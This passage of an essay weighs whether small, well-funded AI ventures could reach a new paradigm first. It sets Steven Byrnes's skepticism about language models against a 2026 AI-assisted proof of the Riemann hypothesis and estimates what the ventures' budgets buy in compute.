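Several companies are looking for something beyond today's language models. Carmack's Keen Technologies raised $20 million in 2022. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, when it had roughly twenty employees. In 2026, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence raised about $1 billion each. At AMI Labs, Yann LeCun wants to build systems that learn how the physical world works. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, is pursuing learning from experience at Ineffable Intelligence. How much of this money the companies have spent is not public.

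If Byrnes is right about hardware, even the smallest of these sums, $20 million, would pay for about 700 training runs of the size he expects. At two dollars an hour, it buys ten million hours on an H100, or about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations if the chips run at 40% of full speed. That is enough for the 585 trials of the easy case above, but far short of 1.2 billion. A billion dollars buys 36,000 runs. The larger ventures therefore have small teams but large budgets, and their investors evidently don't expect a hobbyist's resources to be enough.

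### Language models up to December 2026

The premise that no group with more resources will reach superintelligence first depends largely on whether language models can reach it. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that they never would, whatever developers added to them. He expected them to remain research tools, like programming software and search engines, and not to do research autonomously as humans do.

That expectation has failed in mathematics. Alpöge supplied the initial strategy for the Riemann proof, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the proof as one of several major AI results in a ten-day period, and adds that human researchers still set the agenda.

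Byrnes had defended his view in the summer of 2026, before the proof, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. He argued that reinforcement learning could use half of a model's training computation and still supply only about 0.01% of the information it gains, with imitation supplying the rest. But a small amount of information can make a large difference. In the discussion he gave the example of a problem that takes twenty correct steps in a row. A model with a 10% chance of getting each step right solves it once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises the chance to 95%, it solves the problem 36% of the time. Byrnes wouldn't call that a new way of thinking, but the improvement could be enough for a model to work as a researcher.

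He still held that humans can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models never will, though he found it hard to turn this into concrete predictions. No AI is known to have passed his clearest test, building a billion-dollar business without human help. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, likewise observes that superhuman research arrived before broad autonomy in the real world. So language models may still lack something important, but that claim is much harder to defend than it was in 2025.

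Byrnes also considered whether language models would discover the next paradigm themselves. He doubted it, and said he wasn't sure it mattered, since he was concerned with what would happen afterwards. But it matters a good deal for who finds the paradigm first. AI help lets a few people do the work of many, which favours small teams, but the large companies have more of it and get it earlier. Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude for its August result, so no outside team could have had the same help at the time.
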